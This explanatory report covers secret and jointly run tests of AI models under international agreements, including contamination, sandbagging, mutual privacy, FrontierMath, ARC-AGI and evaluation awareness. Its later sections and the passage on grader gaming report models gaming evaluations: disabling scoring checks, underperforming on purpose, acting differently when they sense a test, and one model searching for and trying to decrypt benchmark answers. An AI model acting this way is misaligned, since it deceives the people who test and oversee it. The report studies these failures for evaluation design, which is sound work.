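# Secret test sets and joint testing of AI models under international agreements

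## What held-out tests are and how they fail

A held-out test set is a collection of questions or tasks that its owner keeps from the developer of an AI model and out of the model's training data. As with a sealed exam, a score measures ability only if the questions are new to the model. Companies, universities and government institutes use these sets to compare models and to look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Some researchers also want to use them to check whether states keep international agreements on AI. Two states that agreed to limit their AI systems would need a way to measure those systems, and neither would want the other to write and score the test alone. One possible answer is joint testing, in which bodies from two or more states plan, run or score a test together. No agreement between rival states yet provides for joint testing.

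### From questions to a threshold

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States but not China. An evaluator first decides what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and then chooses the individual questions or problems, called items. The evaluator gives each item to the model, preferably several times, because answers vary between runs. Scoring multiple-choice answers is mechanical. For longer answers, the evaluator needs a rubric, a written description of what earns each grade. A second language model often applies the rubric, after the evaluator has compared that model's grades with human ones on a sample. The result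 is typically the share of items the model got right, with a margin of error.

The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and training an evaluator uses to bring out the most a model can do. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still know the answer, and a badly worded prompt can make a strong model look weak. Evaluators therefore try different wordings and settings, but if they tune their prompts on the same items they use for the reported score, that score will be too high. To avoid this, the network recommends splitting the items into three parts: two to five items for first experiments, about 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Nobody should look at the last part while tuning, so even an honest evaluator with no opponent has to withhold some questions from its own staff.

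A test score has consequences only if someone has set a threshold beforehand. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. They then tie test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. A treaty could similarly tie a threshold to a legal duty, but it would rely on testing methods that are still new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing "are only beginning to emerge".

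### Why an agreement might rest on tests

Many proposals for limiting AI measure computing power, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that tests measure progress in capabilities more directly. They suggest that states in a race could test each other's models to build trust that everyone is keeping to an agreement to move slowly. They name three conditions: the evaluator must have the model that the other side actually trained or uses, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure.

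An agreement could use tests to cap a capability, for instance by forbidding any model that solves more than a set share of a collection of hacking tasks, or to require a behaviour, such as refusing to help with weapons. Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on present tests for required behaviour, because these tests cannot establish what a model is inclined to do and developers are likely to corrupt them. Five hundred refusals also do not prove that a model will refuse the next request. Caps have a similar weakness. A model that completes a hacking task can do it, but a model that fails may be unable, badly prompted or holding back, and a cap depends on telling these apart.

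In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit of this sort in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing for perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a stated milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic with the company's own figures and pointed out that perplexity takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

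The proposal concerns companies, but states would face the same practical problems. OpenAI measured its own models on what *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes as held-out code, so it was also the test holder, the body with custody of the questions. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) noted that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build one data set for all the companies. They also note that Pachocki did not name anyone to adjudicate.

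### Leakage, contamination and teaching to the test

Leakage occurs when test questions, answers or methods reach the developer or the model before or during a test. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions, answers or close variants. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train language models on large parts of the internet, where published tests also appear. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* later called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different test.

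Answers can also reach a model while the test is running. CAISI found in its own logs that some models had searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking exercises or looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. CAISI calls this "solution contamination". It uses "grader gaming" for cases where a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring, for instance by switching off the checks that would have exposed a wrong answer. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent grader gaming. To counter both problems, evaluators can cut internet access, isolate the test machine and read the transcripts.

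Teaching to the test means improving results on the known form of a test without changing the property it is meant to measure. A developer can do this without having seen any of the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of a program that sorts cases into positive and negative. If its owner learns that the evaluator will count only the share of actual positives the program catches, the owner can raise that share while letting its other results get worse. A program that labelled every case positive would score 100 per cent but be useless. An evaluator may therefore have reason to hide its methods and scoring rules as well as its questions.

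Bucknall and colleagues' main illustration is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The US Environmental Protection Agency certified cars by a published laboratory procedure. According to the agency's 2015 notice of violation, software in certain Volkswagen models detected this procedure from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, inputs that precisely matched the parameters of the federal test. When the car was not being tested, the software made the emission controls less effective. Bucknall and colleagues infer that Volkswagen could not have written software that recognised the test so exactly had it known less about the procedure. They acknowledge that this is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and that there were surely good reasons to publish the procedure. But an AI developer is better placed to cheat than a carmaker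 was. Other people had control of the cars, whereas an AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it hardly needs software to detect the test. Models may also learn to recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

### Two directions of cheating

People usually picture a cheat who wants a high score. That fits a company selling a model, and it fits a treaty clause on required behaviour, where the state wants its model to give the safe answer as often as possible. Let p be the model's true accuracy, the share of items it would get right without having seen any of them, and let f be the share of items that has leaked. Suppose the developer trains the model until it answers every leaked item correctly, and the leaked items are neither harder nor easier than the rest. The leaked part then contributes f to the score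 and the unseen part contributes p(1 - f). Together they make

p + f(1 - p).

This is the most that memorising the leaked items can yield, since the model may not retain all the answers. In an example with invented numbers, a test has 100 items, p = 0.40 and f = 0.30. The model gets all 30 leaked items right and 28 of the other 70, for a score of 0.58. Luck would not explain a gain of 18 points, because one standard error around a score of 0.40 is only about five points on 100 independent items.

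Where a treaty caps a dangerous capability, the incentive turns round. The state now wants a low score, and it can train the model to fail the items it knows. These contribute nothing, and the score drops to

p(1 - f).

In another invented example, a model can solve 60 per cent of the items (p = 0.60), half of the 100 test items have leaked (f = 0.50), and the treaty caps accuracy at 0.40. The model fails the 50 leaked items on purpose and solves 30 of the other 50. It scores 0.30 and passes, though its true accuracy is 1.5 times what the treaty allows. A leak of more than a third of the items would be enough, because two thirds of 0.60 is 0.40. A stronger model needs a bigger leak (more than 55 per cent of the items at p = 0.90), so a partial leak helps a state most when its model is only moderately over the cap.

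A developer that knows the questions can also easily make its model fail them, by removing a few dozen specific answers and leaving the skill intact. If the questions are secret, the developer has to suppress the model's ability in the whole subject, or at least make the model suppress it whenever a test seems to be under way. Secrecy therefore hinders but doesn't rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the developer's design or by the model itself. Larsen and colleagues describe a crude way to sandbag a test that uses a perplexity limit. A model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity, the worst possible score, but could still be extremely capable. This would be easy to spot, but they expect subtler variants. They propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the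 company has hidden. These auditors would need far more access than it takes to ask a list of questions, and Scher and Thiergart warn that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to prove that a tester has elicited all of a system's abilities.

### The mutual privacy problem

The evaluator wants to look inside the model while keeping the test questions secret, but the developer wants to keep the inside of the model secret and watch the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. I_M is everything the model owner, M, knows or has, and I_E is the same for the evaluator, E. This information includes objects such as data sets and the model itself, as well as assurances about what the other side is doing. P_M is the part of I_M that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and P_E is the part of I_E that the evaluator wants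 to keep from the owner. R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator requires, and R_M is the part of I_E that the owner requires.

The overlap P_M ∩ R_E contains whatever the evaluator needs and the owner wants to hide. If anything at all is in it, there is a privacy problem. The overlap P_E ∩ R_M contains whatever the owner needs and the evaluator wants to hide. When neither overlap is empty, the problem is mutual. The contents of the four sets vary from test to test, but typical entries are these:

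| | Wants to hide | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights (the learned numbers that make up the model); architecture; training methods and data; the exact version tested; versions without safeguards; how the model generates its answers; details of safety measures | That the evaluator stays within agreed bounds; that the evaluator keeps the owner's secrets safe |
| Evaluator | Questions and answers; methods; scoring rules | Which version is under test; how a version without safeguards performs; what was in the training data; the probabilities behind each answer; sometimes the weights and other internals |

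The model owner has no direct need to read the questions, but it wants to watch the test to be sure that the evaluator is behaving properly, and anyone who watches sees the questions. In current practice the owner can see them anyway, because most outside evaluators send their questions over the internet to a model on the owner's machines. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no record of what passes through their systems, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could check such a promise.

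The evaluator also can't be sure that the model it tests is the one people will use. An owner could submit a cautious version for testing and release a more useful one, and the score would not apply to the released version. This problem may be among the easier ones to solve. Each version could have an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works, but the evaluator would have to be able to confirm that the identifier belongs to the model in use.

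Bucknall and colleagues also found that nearly all published schemes for secure auditing protect the owner. In one, the owner reads and approves all of the auditor's code. They attribute part of the imbalance in practice to bargaining power, since testing is voluntary and a developer who dislikes the terms can refuse. A badly drafted legal duty could reverse the imbalance and endanger the model's security. The remedies they point to are a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs, cryptography, and secure enclaves (protected parts of a chip whose contents the machine's operator cannot read). An intermediary requires no new technology, but both sides must trust it.

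Rival states would find it hard to agree on a party they both trust, and the secrets involved are more sensitive. Governments treat the weights of leading models as a security matter, and a good set of questions on cyberattack or biological weapons itself contains dangerous knowledge. The questions could also show a rival what the testing state knows. Scher and Thiergart add that today's outside testing relies almost entirely on developers not acting as adversaries, which rivals cannot assume in a treaty. They write that the tested state would have to take part, but that the arrangement should not depend on its honesty.

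### The case against secrecy

Outsiders cannot judge the quality of a secret test because they cannot read its questions. Tests contain mistakes, and finding them requires access. When OpenAI audited a coding test, a first filter flagged 286 potentially broken tasks. Software agents with access to the code behind each task, and experienced programmers, then had to separate the faulty tasks from the merely difficult ones. If a state were accused of breaking a cap because of a test whose questions it was not allowed to see, it would have good grounds to protest that the test was at fault.

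Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling and give two replies. First, an accreditation body could examine evaluators and approve those that meet a standard, so that the public could rely on their competence without seeing the tests. Second, secrecy can vary with the subject, with closed tests where national security is at stake and more open ones elsewhere. Both replies seem sound within one country but weaker between rival states. The two states would first have to agree on who accredits, and the capabilities a treaty would most likely cap are those that would need closed tests under the second reply. An accreditation body with members from both states would help, though it would increase the number of people who could leak the tests.

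A second objection is that secrecy wastes the developer's knowledge. After an outside group (now named METR) tested one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. They would still rather keep evaluators independent and give them deeper access and more information, even if evaluators then rediscover some known facts. That preference is easy to defend for a treaty cap, because a state with something to hide has no reason to offer useful advice.

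### Four questions for every case

Any arrangement for secret or joint testing can be described by who holds the questions, who runs the model, who sees the results, and what each side must take on trust. A simple example is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme announced in July 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs. Owners of unpublished data submit a data set and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST brings the data and models together in a closed environment. The first tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

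- **Who holds the questions?** NIST and the owner of each data set. Developers never see the data.
- **Who runs the model?** NIST, in its own closed environment, so the questions do not pass through the developer's machines.
- **Who sees the results?** The owner of the data learns how leading models did on its task. Each developer learns how its own model did and how it compares with the others.
- **What must each side take on trust?** The developer trusts NIST to guard the model and score it fairly, the owner of the data trusts NIST to keep the data in, and NIST trusts that the developer has submitted the model it really uses.

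## Leaked questions and private benchmarks

In the NIST programme, developers never see the test data. Few benchmarks (tests that many groups use to compare models) are this strict, and many have leaked. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 study in which Xu and colleagues searched 31 language models for traces of well-known test questions and found strong evidence of leakage in roughly half. Some questions had got into pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and some into later training. Outsiders can't tell from this count how much the leaks raised the models' scores, because they rarely know how often a model saw each question.

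### What contamination does to a score

To measure the effect of leaked questions, researchers have to contaminate models on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used MATH, a published set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained dozens of small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million weights, and mixed 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test into the training text. Each model then wrote out solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

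With up to ten copies, the models did about as badly as clean ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Clean models of this size can do almost no competition mathematics, so p in the inflation formula was close to zero and nearly the whole score was inflation. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this with two altered versions of the test, one that changed only the wording and one that changed only the numbers. The contaminated models fell back to the level of the clean ones on both, scoring at most 0.04 per cent.

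A hundred copies of MATH is a large share of the training text, about 2 per cent for the largest model. MATH has about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and that model trained on about 6.9 billion. Accidental leaks are unlikely to reach that share in a commercial model, but a developer who wanted to cheat could easily reach it.

Much smaller doses showed up in the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and from which perplexity is calculated. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss on the MATH solutions to the curve

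L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computing power spent on training, R is the number of copies, and C₀ and α are fitted constants for each R. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer spent. It fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. A single copy was enough to take almost all the models below the floor for clean training. Schaeffer and colleagues note a possible conflict with earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who called word-for-word memorising from one viewing an illusion, and the floor itself is an extrapolation from small models. If the result holds for large ones, it is awkward for the perplexity limits that Pachocki proposed. A few stray copies of the reference text could make a model look far stronger than it is.

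The effect of contamination also depends on what happens afterwards. Training for longer on fresh text diluted it. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had trained on fewer than ten copies and worsened them in models that had trained on more, apparently because those models were forgetting what they had memorised. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0 to 1, scores fell to about half in lightly contaminated models but to as little as a fortieth in heavily contaminated ones. A model reciting a memorised solution can go wrong after one unlucky word, and a long solution offers more chances for that.

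These models are tiny by commercial standards, and the team trained only one for each combination of size and dose. The experiment could not capture how memory and ability would mix in a large model that can really solve some of the problems.

### Detecting a leak

The most direct check for leaked questions is to test models on a new set of problems of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote such a set, GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models of the time dropped only slightly. Under a treaty cap the pattern would reverse, because a model that fails the leaked problems on purpose would do better on the new ones.

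But the gap between the scores is informative only if the twin is equally hard. The comparison also can't detect whether a developer has drilled the model on thousands of similar problems, which raises both scores, or whether a state has suppressed the model's ability in the whole subject, which lowers both.

Test authors can also put a marker in their files, a long random string that appears nowhere else. Honest developers search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string, the file was almost certainly in its training data. The marker works well against accidental training on the test, but it does nothing if someone copies the questions without it, and anyone trying to cheat would remove it.

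A third approach uses likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to a text. One version compares the questions in their original order with the same questions shuffled. A model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the original order. Judging by the MATH experiment, likelihood checks might detect contamination too slight to affect a score. However, Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Hayes and colleagues, who found that even strong methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data have limited success. The evaluator also needs the probabilities behind the model's answers, which owners often withhold. A developer can also defeat the check by paraphrasing the questions before training on them.

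All these methods work best against careless developers. A state that had stolen a test and expected to be checked could paraphrase the questions, remove the markers and refuse access to probabilities. The twin would then be the main defence.

### How a test wears out without a leak

A test can lose value even if nobody outside ever reads a question. A developer that can submit a model as often as it likes can make small changes and keep only those that raise the score. Some of these changes will have improved the model, but others just happen to suit the questions in the set, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

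Picking the best of many versions has a similar effect. On the same 100-item test, the standard error for a model with a true accuracy of 40 per cent is about five points. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the best will on average score about 50 per cent, two standard errors too high. A state under a cap would instead pick the lowest-scoring version, which would average about 30 per cent.

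Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry method to turn the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test several private versions at once and publish only the score they liked. In the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the one for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard.

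Bradley-Terry ratings assume a fair sample of each model's results. If β̂₁, ..., β̂_N are the measured ratings of N versions drawn from the same distribution, then

E[max(β̂₁, ..., β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

for every version k, provided that N is at least two and the ratings vary at all. The size of the bias is less certain. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one summary of their simulation and about 50 points from twenty in another passage. Their experiment on the live site is easier to interpret. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it received 1,069 points one time and 1,052 the other. The difference was well within the margin of error, but four other models stood between the two entries. With two slightly different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models stood between them. Several of the authors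 work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there, a connection they disclose.

Companies also learned from the questions. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every question users put to it, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data. To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained models on mixtures with different shares of it. The model trained with none won 23.5 per cent of its contests on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the site's rankings, and the model trained with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. The data helped little on other tasks, so the gain came mostly from teaching to the test.

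Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Both rules would also work in a treaty. A test holder could go further and report only whether a model passed. A score from 0 to 100 can reveal up to 6.7 bits of information about the test, while a pass or fail reveals at most one. But a state whose model failed would then have even less evidence to dispute the result.

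### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians worked on it, and the leading models at first solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. Epoch kept nearly all of them off the internet, so ordinary contamination was unlikely, but the source of the benchmark's funding raised concerns.

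OpenAI commissioned and owns FrontierMath's 300 core problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for all but a holdout of about 50 problems, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

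The contract also barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its consent. Epoch asked for consent before the November launch and received it before OpenAI announced a new model, o3. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but it did not disclose the terms on ownership and access until the later clarification. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them did not know. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to publish this information.

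Epoch had only a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems, according to an Epoch statement on the page of the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's record score accurately, but wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it" before testing the model on the holdout set, which was still in development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

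None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says OpenAI was probably doing something like this, at least indirectly. It also notes that OpenAI's own score for its o3-mini model was 21 points higher than Epoch's, or about three times as high. Better elicitation could explain that gap, so it is only weak evidence that OpenAI used the scores this way.

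Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4, and withheld part of it from OpenAI. It could then check for cheating by testing whether an OpenAI model does better on the problems OpenAI has than on the withheld ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the figures for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Problems | Number | Does OpenAI have the questions? | Does it have the solutions? | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
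|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No | 42% |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3 the model did better on the shared problems, and in Tier 4 it did much better on the held-out ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, which is somewhat reassuring, but the held-out sets are small enough that a moderate leak could go unnoticed. With 237 shared problems and 53 held-out ones, the gap would have to be about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

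The holdout in Tiers 1–3 is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them or wait until its own models can. The 20 withheld problems in Tier 4 have better protection, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes running GPT-5 Pro on the tier through OpenAI's web app and then through its API, the interface that outside programs use to send questions to a model. Both methods required sending the questions to OpenAI's servers, including those Epoch had kept out of the contract.

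On the report's four questions, Epoch and OpenAI both hold most of the problems, Epoch runs the tests on models that stay with their developers, and Epoch publishes the results. Everyone else has to trust a spoken promise from OpenAI and Epoch's account of what it withheld. Two companies competing for customers can perhaps accept that, but a state would not if its rival had commissioned the test.

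### Errors, and a solved benchmark

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath helped expose mistakes in the benchmark. While testing its models, the company noticed more than expected, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screen the problems before mathematicians reviewed them. The revised version came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42 per cent of the collection. Of the 338 that remain, 12 are public.

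So a test written by experts, with a well-informed sponsor and more than a year of use, had faults in two problems out of five. Public tests have faults too, and so does the software that scores them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program gave MATH's own reference solutions only about 70 per cent. They could fix that bug because they had access to the program and the answers. When a test is secret, searching for mistakes can spread the questions. Unless Epoch made special arrangements, its screening sent problems to models that two competing developers control.

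Scores on the corrected version rose quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on the day of release. On Tier 4, henry gives 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier first appeared in July 2025. Over many attempts, AI models have together solved every problem in the tier at least once. Leakage to OpenAI cannot be the main reason for the rise, because the contract gives Anthropic no access to the problems and its model still solved about 90 per cent of them.

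Even a secret question may have a public answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, but according to a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, it apparently found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper. Epoch allows web searches, so the model broke no rule, but the result measured something other than what the author intended.

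Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents its newest test, a public set of 68 problems from mathematician Paul Erdős's list, all still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At launch there were no answers to leak, but once somebody publishes a proof, later models can learn it. According to henry, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. This approach would be hard to copy in a treaty test, because few dangerous skills can be checked mechanically, as Lean proofs can, and no government would publish a list of unsolved problems in weapons design.

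### ARC-AGI and the company's server

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the original version, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles come in three sets. Anyone can download the public set. The organisers use the semi-private set to test companies' models over the internet and accept that the companies could record the puzzles. They use the fully private set only for programs they can run themselves with no outside connection.

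Bucknall and colleagues explain that the organisers tested OpenAI's o3 on the semi-private set and kept the fully private one back because the model was available only through OpenAI's own servers. Questions reach an ordinary company server as readable text, and Trask and colleagues point out that they could accidentally end up in later training data, even under a contract and a promise to keep no logs.

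If a developer publishes a model's weights, the evaluator can download them and keep the questions on its own machines. If the model is closed, the evaluator could ask for a copy of the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no case where an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. The remaining technical option is to run the test inside a secure enclave.

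Even if the test questions stay secret, testers must still choose which software to run around the model, and that choice can change the score. ARC Prize recorded two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version: 62.7 per cent with its standard software and 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the higher figure. If an agreement capped scores at, say, 80 per cent, the model would pass with the standard software and fail with the adapter, so the state that owned it would have an incentive to argue for the standard software.

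A private test set therefore usually gives no protection against whoever runs the model, because they can see the questions. If a rival insists on keeping its model on its own ordinary servers, the test holder should treat every set it sends as leaked. It could prepair several sets of equal difficulty, use a new one for each test, and later compare a model's results on an old set and a new one to look for signs of training on the old. This would take a lot of work, because a single Tier 4 problem took weeks of research and a comparison that could detect a modest leak would need hundreds of such problems.

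## Models that recognise a test they have not seen

Fresh questions stop a model from reciting memorised answers, but they don't hide that it is being tested. Exam problems tend to be tidy and self-contained, with a fixed answer format and no sign that anybody needs the result. Volkswagen's software relied on exact details of the test procedure, but a language model may recognise a test from a general impression of what tests look like, since its training text contains many of them.

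### How well models tell tests from real use

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability under controlled conditions. Two members of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. The team collected 746 transcripts of chats and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five either-or questions about each, for instance whether the person seemed to have a genuine need for the answer. The score of a transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test:

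P(eval) = (v₁ + ... + v_K) / K,

where K is the number of questions and each v is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". Since a wording that works on one model can fail on another, the team used a fifth of the transcripts to pick the best questions for each model from a list of 20.

They then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. In an earlier study by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts and nine models, the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks,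 in which a model works through many steps with software tools. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two models from Chinese developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These figures probably overstate what a model notices unprompted, because the questions raise the possibility of a test. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, assuming that the models answer honestly, but nobody has checked this. The scores for real-use transcripts also depended on which model had written them, which explained 11.25 per cent of the variation. Every model judged those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike.

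Making the tasks useful may not be enough to disguise a test. When GPT-5.4 was asked about the motive behind transcripts from two sets of realistic programming and office tasks, it almost never answered that the motive was to measure a model. But when asked where the same transcripts came from, it answered that they came from a test more than 89 per cent of the time.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

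A model could recognise every test and still behave as usual. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent in the middle of a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

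A test holder therefore has a reason to conceal a test's purpose as well as its questions. But a model that guesses the purpose wrongly may then look less safe than it is, and a state accused because of that result could fairly object.

A small experiment on a newer model had a different outcome. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a software environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but this fell to 7 per cent when peralice added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line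 hints at what the test measures, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

Anthropic examines its models' internal states for signs that they recognise a test and let this affect their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one such audit, described in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the report that a developer publishes with a new model). An investigator examined the model's internal states with interpretability tools. A second model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the audited model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card doesn't give the direction or size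 of the effect, so readers can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

Anthropic tested whether suspicion affects behaviour in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing a feature can have side effects, but this is decent evidence that suspicion had been preventing some misbehaviour. Outside evaluators have also had to discount results for this reason. The LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

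### The BrowseComp incident

A model that recognises a test can also look for the answers. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in some cases on BrowseComp, a public benchmark for models that search the web. It stopped working on the problem, searched online for the benchmark's answers and tried to decrypt them.

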